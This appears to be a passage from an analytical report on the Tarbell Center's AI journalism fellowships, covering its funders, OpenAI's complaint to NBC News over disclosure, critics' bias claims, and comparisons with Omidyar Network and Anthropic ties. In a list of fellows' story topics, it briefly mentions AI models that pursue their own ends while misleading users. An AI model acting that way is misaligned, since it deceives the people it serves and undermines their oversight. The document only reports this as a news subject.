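NPR is also a partner newsroom for the fellowship, so the center now supports its journalism in three ways. NPR is probably too large to become dependent on the center, but a single desk or show might, and $480,000 could be a large part of a new podcast's budget. The two awards also carry different risks. The Power and Influence desk exists to investigate people who use money to gain political power, and some of the center's donors fit that description. *Machine Gods* depends more on its hosts' opinions. They had a large audience before the grant, so the center is funding established voices as well as looking for new ones.

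Newton's connection with the center is older than the show. Abu-Fadel reported that Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with the center through *Platformer* and that it had not interfered in editorial decisions. Roose's account is helpful, but he was describing his colleague's experience, and their show had just received $480,000. Within two years, Newton had employed the center's fellows, judged other journalists' pitches and received its money, though his seat on the panel for small grants does not mean he had any say over the new fund. Overlapping roles like these are hard to avoid because few reporters specialize in AI, but they make it more important for the center to explain who chose the first recipients and which other projects they considered.

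The two awards total $730,000, or 7.3% of the $10 million. The first open round closes on December 11, 2026, so the center hasn't chosen that round's winners yet. To meet its target, it would have to commit the remaining $9.27 million in less than 13 months, or about $730,000 a month. That pace will favor large grants. The center would need to make 19 more grants at the usual maximum of $500,000, or 186 at $50,000.

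### The Argument

Open Philanthropy has also funded journalism without going through the center. In 2025 it gave $1 million to *The Argument*, an online magazine founded that year by Jerusalem Demsas, a former writer at the *Atlantic*. The grant was for journalism on economic growth and "abundance", the idea that governments should make it easier to build things such as homes and power plants. The magazine also publishes articles on AI, but the grant was not for that coverage.

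The grant is more than twice the size of the one to *Machine Gods*, but it is for articles about housing, so counting it as Open Philanthropy's spending on AI journalism would be misleading. It could free up other funds for articles about AI, but so could almost any grant to a publication that covers both subjects. More importantly, *The Argument* received its money directly from the grantmaker. The Tarbell Center is a separate organization that chooses who receives its grants, so the newsrooms it funds need never deal with Coefficient Giving. *The Argument* has no intermediary, so its editors have to protect their independence from the grantmaker themselves.

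## The NBC News dispute and the charge that a funder shapes coverage

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

On October 10, 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, publicly accused OpenAI of using intimidation tactics. Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, California's transparency law for the leading AI companies. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) covered Calvin's claims that OpenAI had tried to undermine the bill while legislators were debating it and had used its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext.

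About five days later, NBC News published a story by its Tarbell fellow about legal threats OpenAI had made against nonprofits critical of the company. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which had given the Tarbell Center $150,000.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, it objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting. Its representatives pointed out that the center paid the fellow and that the Future of Life Institute helped fund the center. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint.

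OpenAI had a point about disclosure, because readers of a story about how a company treats its critics would want to know that one of those critics funds the organization paying the reporter. Cillian Crosson, the center's director, said it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the story was wrong, but it does not explain why the story first ran without the disclosure.

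The connection was also weaker than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute's gift made up less than 1% of the center's recorded funding, and Civic Tech Field Guide dates the gift to 2024, the year before the story. It was for small grants to established journalists, not fellows' salaries, though that restriction does not remove the conflict, because money for one program can free up money for another. Fortune had also already covered Calvin's accusations, which suggests that the subject would have received attention without the fellowship.

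NBC's note concerned only the Future of Life Institute, according to Tani and the Washington Examiner. Coefficient Giving has given the center about 150 times as much and has ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. That was arguably the more important connection for a story critical of OpenAI.

### Control of individual stories

The most serious accusation would be that donors tell reporters what to write. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, told Tani that the organization has "no involvement in coverage decisions". The center and people at three host newsrooms also said that editors, not funders, guide the fellows. No public evidence contradicts them, and OpenAI does not seem to have made this accusation in its complaint to NBC.

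Denials from people with something to lose are weak evidence, but the way the fellowship works is more reassuring. To control a story at NBC, a donor would need the cooperation of the center, the fellow and an NBC editor who owes the donor nothing. Any of them could tell another journalist about the interference, and by late 2025 reporters at two publications were looking into the center's influence.

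Independent judges are hard to find because journalism funders and journalists often know one another. Bajekal used to be executive editor of *Time*, which has had four Tarbell fellows. Tani asked a leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media about the fellowship, but that person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

Academic research on other foundations suggests that influence is more likely to be indirect. For *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed journalists at nonprofit outlets that cover international news, along with people at the foundations and intermediaries that supported them. They found that foundations did not try to dictate what journalists wrote, but that the funding led journalists to take on more tasks besides reporting. It also gave them reasons to produce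 longer stories, with an impact they could demonstrate, on subjects outside the daily news that the foundations cared about.

The study was not about AI, and interviews can miss influence that people have not noticed or do not want to admit. But the incentives it describes resemble those in the center's reporting grants, where the center chooses the priority subjects and a panel weighs each pitch's potential impact.

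### Choosing the reporters

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thinks the firewall comes too late. He wrote in response to Tani's article that the center "has already exercised its influence through the selection of fellowship winners". On this view, a donor doesn't need to interfere with reporters who already share its concerns.

The center said on its website, in a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner, that it evaluates applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." But its 2025 call for applications on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for people concerned about AI's risks. The center dropped that phrase from its 2026 call.

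The fellow who wrote the OpenAI story belonged to the 2025 class. The center may still have judged that year's applications without regard to ideology, but it could choose only among people who applied, and host newsrooms see only the candidates who pass its screening. Downes's argument therefore has some support for that class, though it is hard to say how much without knowing how many fellows came through the Forum and how many held these views before they applied.

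It is weaker for later classes. i79 Media's *2026 Tarbell Fellowship for journalists interested in artificial intelligence*, a listing of the 2026 call, describes the program without mentioning risk. Applications closed on January 7, 2026, so the center was recruiting with the new wording at around the time critics were writing about it. The center may have changed the wording because of the criticism, or because it wanted more experienced journalists, some of whom would be put off by being asked to share a particular worry. The center also advertised again on the Effective Altruism Forum for 2026, which would still attract a disproportionate number of people from the movement, whatever the post said.

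There is also a reasonable case for hiring reporters who worry about AI. Few editors would reject a climate reporter for believing that climate change is dangerous, and the center wants newsrooms to treat AI with at least as much urgency. But the comparison is limited, because experts disagree far more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about whether the planet is warming. A reporter who has already made up their mind may find it harder to treat both sides fairly. A good editor can correct for this in an individual story, but may have more trouble noticing which stories the reporter never pitches.

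### Paying for more coverage

A donor could change news coverage by paying for enough reporters, even if those reporters were neutral. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a Tarbell fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. According to Tani, accelerationists, who want AI to develop quickly with few restrictions, believe that newsrooms are favoring an ideology in return for free labor.

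The center exists to add coverage, so it can hardly deny doing so. Crosson argues in its defense that AI companies are becoming some of the most powerful organizations in the world and that journalists should investigate them. OpenAI's critics would agree, and so might many editors who have no view on AI catastrophe but cannot afford another reporter.

The 2025 class would provide about 12 years of full-time reporting:

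- 16 fellows × 9 months = 144 months

That is little compared with all the technology journalism published in a year. It could matter much more at a newsroom with only two or three people covering AI, especially one that is cutting jobs elsewhere. NBC could not have used the fellow's salary to keep a courts reporter, so the donation probably did not cause anyone to lose a job. But it kept a reporter on AI while NBC may have lost reporters covering other subjects.

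More coverage of AI does not necessarily mean more negative coverage. To show that the center is biasing the news, a critic would need evidence that fellows write different stories than their colleagues would have.

The Washington Examiner tried to provide this evidence in November 2025 by reviewing articles by the 2025 class. It found that safety and regulation were "among the topics that appeared most frequently". It did not report how many articles it had read, how many fell under each topic, or how it had classified them. It also did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same newsrooms, who may write about safety and regulation just as often, since both were major stories in 2025. The class had started work only that September, so the review covered less than three months of a nine-month placement.

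Most of the subjects it listed are not distinctive to effective altruism. They include:

- chatbots and self-harm or eating disorders
- the security of sensitive data
- deepfakes and misinformation
- cheating
- bigotry in AI models
- the energy that data centers use
- models that pursue their own ends while misleading users

Only the last is a central concern for people who fear AI could escape human control. Many critics of effective altruism write about bigotry and energy use, and some consider talk of extinction a distraction from such problems. The energy stories fit especially poorly with the theory that fellows promote their funder's views, because the center's own newsletter, *Transformer*, has been dismissive of much of the debate over AI's environmental impact.

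The review did find "a handful" of positive stories. A fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported that AI had made research more efficient at a Chinese technology firm. A few days later, the same fellow covered a study suggesting that excessive flattery by AI models could harm mental health. The Washington Examiner presented the second story as a reason to discount the first, though covering both seems normal for an AI reporter. It also argued that negative headlines attract more readers and often suit effective altruists, but that would also be true of negative headlines by reporters the center has never paid.

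The accusation could still be correct, because the review shows only that fellows cover the problems of AI, as most reporters on the subject do. A better test would have people with different views on AI classify stories by fellows and by colleagues on the same desk over the same months, with the writers' names removed. If fellows wrote about catastrophe much more often, or quoted Coefficient Giving's grantees more often, that would be good evidence of influence.

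### Firewalls and disclosure

The center has one firewall that keeps its donors out of its decisions about journalism and another that keeps the center itself out of decisions by fellows and their editors. It also publishes the names of donors who have given more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support to readers.

The donor list shows who funds the center more clearly than how much the center depends on them. When the Washington Examiner consulted the list, it showed the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as each giving between $100,000 and $1 million. It identified Open Philanthropy as the largest donor, but a reader would need a source like Manifund's database to learn that Open Philanthropy had provided nearly nine-tenths of the recorded money.

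The NBC case exposed a gap in these rules. Readers can learn from a note that the center supports a reporter and still not know that one of the center's donors appears in the story. The host newsroom has to check the people and groups in each article against the donor list, because the center cannot easily do so before publication without reading a draft, which would break its firewall. But the newsroom's editors may know little about who funds the center. The center could give each host a current list of its donors and their main interests in AI companies, so that editors could check a story in a few minutes.

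Other funders face similar problems. The American Journalism Project supports local news in the United States. Under its *Gift Acceptance Policy*, donors agree to respect its operational independence and the editorial independence of the outlets it supports. It refuses donations from political parties, elected officials and candidates. The Poynter Institute, a nonprofit that trains journalists, has released a free toolkit to help funders anticipate conflicts of interest, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*.

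### OpenAI and Omidyar Network

OpenAI also funds journalism. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project $5 million to help local newsrooms experiment with AI, and offered up to $5 million more in credits for its products. The following year, OpenAI and Microsoft backed a Lenfest Institute program that put AI specialists in metropolitan newsrooms. The *Seattle Times*, one of the first participants, is now also a partner of the Tarbell Center.

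OpenAI's gifts mostly support the use of AI in journalism, while the center's money supports reporting about AI. A newsroom that relies on OpenAI's credits could become reluctant to criticize the company, but the gifts do not pay anyone to cover it. OpenAI cannot easily object to outside funding in general, because its own giving relied on an intermediary and a promise of editorial independence, but this does not weaken its complaint to NBC about disclosure.

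Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, is a closer comparison. It has run residencies for freelance technology journalists since 2023. Its advertisement for the latest class, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered $8,000 a month for six months and $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in total. Residents would publish about one piece a month and check in with staff about twice a month. The organization gave priority to subjects such as market concentration, worker power and the regulation of technology, and promised to have no say over residents' work.

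In this program, the original donor chooses the reporters and talks to them regularly. Coefficient Giving doesn't choose Tarbell fellows or talk to them regularly, and the center and a host newsroom stand between it and the fellows. The two programs also share some people. Sharon Weinberger, one of the nine residents Omidyar Network (2026) announced in January, sat on the panel for the center's reporting grants that March.

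Omidyar has a direct financial interest in one of the companies its residents may cover. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought Anthropic stock alongside two other foundations, in a sale arising from FTX's bankruptcy. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organization, later reported that a *Guardian* series on AI had launched without disclosing this investment and that the newspaper added a note afterward. NBC's disclosure also came after publication.

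### Jasmine Sun and the Anthropic connection

By September 2026, critics were paying more attention to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's first article on the center had described the center's backers as donors skeptical of AI. Its second, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), described the supporters of groups issuing AI warnings as the company's allies. Critics can accuse the same people of stoking fear of AI and of helping Anthropic because the company presents itself as unusually careful, so public alarm could help it against its rivals. But some of the fellows have written critical stories about Anthropic, which fits this theory poorly.

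Two months later, the website ZeroHedge raised a similar concern about Jasmine Sun, a writer who had received money from both Omidyar and the Tarbell Center. The *New York Times* announced on November 17 that it had hired Sun to write a weekly AI newsletter for its opinion section. The next day, as Anthropic priced its shares for their stock market debut, the newspaper published Sun's essay about a year of conversations with the company's employees. The essay did not mention the Omidyar money, according to *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* (2026), a summary of the ZeroHedge article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

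Omidyar's announcements confirm that Sun was a resident in 2026 and that Omidyar had bought Anthropic shares, and its advertisement gives the $50,000 figure. ZeroHedge valued Omidyar's stake at more than $55 million when trading began. The residency was due to end in July, four months before the essay appeared, but the year of conversations probably overlapped with it. Omidyar had also said that Sun would use the residency to examine "the communities, values, and subcultures that drive the AI industry", a subject close to the essay's. These links make a strong case for disclosure, but they are not evidence that Omidyar influenced what Sun wrote, and Omidyar says its residents have full editorial control.

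The Tarbell Center did not fund the *Times* essay. Crosson said that it had funded an article by Sun about data centers, published in August 2026, and that the article disclosed the grant. The center still has an indirect link to Anthropic, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. ZeroHedge put Coefficient Giving's support for the center at more than $4.7 million, about a fifth of the $23.1 million in Manifund's database. An editor might reasonably mention the Tarbell grant when Sun writes about Anthropic, but the case for this is weaker than for mentioning the Omidyar residency, which paid for work on much the same subject.
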